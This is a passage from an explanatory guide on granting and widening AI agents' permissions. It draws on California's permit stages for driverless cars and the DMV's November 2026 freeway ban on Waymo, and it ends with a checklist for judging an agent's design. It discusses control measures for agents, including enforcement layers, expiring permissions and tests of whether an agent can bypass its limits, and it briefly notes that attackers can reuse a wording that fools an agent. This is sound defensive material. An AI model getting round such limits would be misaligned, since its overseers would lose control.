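The bound applies only if future actions resemble past ones and the same agent carries them out. A new model version restarts the count, even if its developer released it to fix errors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating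 whether the update failed.

Earlier tests of the enforcement layer still count. The company can also rebuild part of the agent's track record with little effort by running the new version on stored requests before it goes live.

The count also restarts when conditions change. A refund agent with a clean record from the spring, for example, has not yet handled the returns that follow Christmas.

An agent's average error rate is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do. If one wording in 100,000 fools the agent, ordinary customers will hardly ever use it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The company therefore has to rely on the agent's limits to cap the harm from attacks.

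### California's permits for driverless vehicles

California requires evidence before each widening of a driverless vehicle's permission. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to run driverless cars has to go through three stages:

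| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Evidence for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver who can take over immediately | 50,000 test miles |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | Another 50,000 test miles, operating data and a safety case |
| Commercial service | Nobody | To widen the permitted conditions, 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each of the first two stages. Teamsters California is suing the DMV over the truck rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

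A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI, among other subjects, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. The company also reports collisions, braking events and cases of vehicles getting stuck, so the record includes some warning signs as well as crashes.

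The test miles must cover the whole "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day the company designed the system for. The company must also certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside that domain. This prevents it from collecting easy miles on quiet streets and then moving to harder roads.

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a fault would show only that faults happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, which is little more than a year's driving for an average American. Road accidents in the United States kill about one person for every 80 million miles driven. To show by mileage alone that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. The required 50,000 miles can therefore reveal frequent faults, but the company has to use the safety case to argue that rare ones are unlikely.

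The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and only six that have received permits to test without one. Widening the limits can also involve a second regulator. Huneycutt (2026), an official at the California Public Utilities Commission, lists two approvals that Waymo sought when it expanded its area, one for an updated passenger safety plan and one for a new vehicle platform.

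The DMV can narrow a permission without revoking it, by limiting a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive. It can also revoke a permit if operation poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### How Waymo lost its freeway permission

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused the service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July.

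The problem came back. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. On 6 November the company changed its operating area so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", citing three that entered an active construction zone near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo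 robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its crash rate per million miles was also falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone still lowers that rate. Waymo's overall record is therefore weak evidence of how its cars handle closed lanes.

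The 3/n rule also gives an estimate of how long Waymo would need to test a fix. There were eleven entries between 1 October and 11 November, or about one every four days. Waymo would therefore need about 12 days of normal freeway service without an entry to be 95 per cent sure that a fix had reduced this rate at all. It would need longer if the entries were not independent, which is possible because three happened on one day.

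The ban left Waymo's service on ordinary streets in place. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states. It says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect returns its freeway service to the first stage. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that Waymo had its own process for expanding step by step, with closed-course trials and phased road tests. Those steps did not prevent the failures. To regain permission, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

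The California DMV can act before it has a full explanation. Its January 2026 draft of the testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines an imminent hazard as a condition likely to cause severe injury if operation continues until an investigation is complete. An agent's owner can apply the same principle by writing down in advance which events return the agent to the previous stage, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

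### Widening the refund agent's cap

The shop can widen its agent's permission in the same way. Each supervisor's check costs $2, so at a cap of L dollars the shop can tolerate an error rate of 2/L. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 1.5L checked decisions without an error before setting that cap.

| New cap | Tolerable error rate | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 30 |
| $50 | 4% | 75 |
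| $100 | 2% | 150 |
| $200 | 1% | 300 |

The decisions have to come from the range the shop wants to add. A thousand clean refunds below $50 are weak evidence about refunds between $50 and $100, which may involve different goods and more fraud. The agent can propose refunds in that range while supervisors still decide. Six per cent of the replayed requests fell in that range. At the shop's 400 requests a day, that is 24, so collecting 150 decisions takes about a week. The supervisors have to decide before they see the agent's proposal, or they may simply agree with it.

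The table covers honest mistakes and average costs. Before each increase, the shop also has to recalculate the most the agent could pay out before someone stopped it.

### Permissions that grow unnoticed

Permissions also widen without anyone deciding to move to the next stage. For example, someone grants access for one urgent job and forgets to remove it. A supplier adds a "forward" function to a mail tool already on the allow-list. A manager raises a limit slightly because the last increase caused no trouble.

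Small increases add up quickly. If the company raises the account-closing agent's limit of 40 an hour by ten per cent every month, the limit reaches 125 after a year. An error that lasts 45 minutes could then close 114 accounts instead of 50.

Independent evidence on how agents' permissions grow over time is scarce. The study of GitHub workflows found surplus permissions almost everywhere, but it doesn't show how much of the surplus was there from the start.

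A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Companies have to apply to renew California's testing permits, for example. Each of an agent's permissions can have a record of why it exists, who owns it, when it expires and when the agent last used it. The owner should be a named person, because members of a team can easily assume that someone else is keeping watch. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the permission ends.

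At each review, the owner can remove permissions that the agent has not used for, say, 90 days. Emergency permissions are an exception because they normally go unused for long periods, so a drill is a better test of whether they are still needed. The reviewer should also compare the whole set of permissions with the set at the last full test, because checking only the latest change would miss gradual increases and new harmful combinations. Fixing the version of each tool prevents a supplier's update from adding functions between reviews.

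### A checklist for judging a design

Someone assessing another party's agent should ask for test results, calculations and logs, because a written policy doesn't show that anything enforces it.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the task need an agent? | A comparison with a script or existing tool on the same cases |
| What is the worst single action, and can anyone undo it? | A timed recovery from that action on a test copy |
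| Which actions can the agent take, and with what values? | The rules that the software enforces, and a list of every credential the agent can reach |
| What could it do by combining permissions or acting through other agents? | A map of what each agent can read, write and approve |
| Which states must the system stay in? | The calculation of the safe set, including delays and measurement errors |
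| How much can an error change before someone stops it? | The exposure calculation for all agents together, using the slowest drill |
| What happens after the agent stops? | A measurement of the largest change, including delayed effects |
| Can the agent change or bypass its limits? | Results of wrong commands sent directly to the enforcement layer, and a list of every other route to the system |
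| What happens if a sensor or connection fails? | Tests with frozen, missing and briefly false readings, and with lost replies |
| Do approvers read the requests? | The share of deliberately wrong test requests that they rejected |
| Do the limits allow the agent to do its job? | A replay that includes bad days, and a review of recent refusals |
| What does the agent's good record cover? | The number of checked actions, the model version, the conditions and how people would have noticed an error |
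| Who can widen a limit, and what would narrow it again? | A named owner, an expiry date and a written condition for withdrawal |
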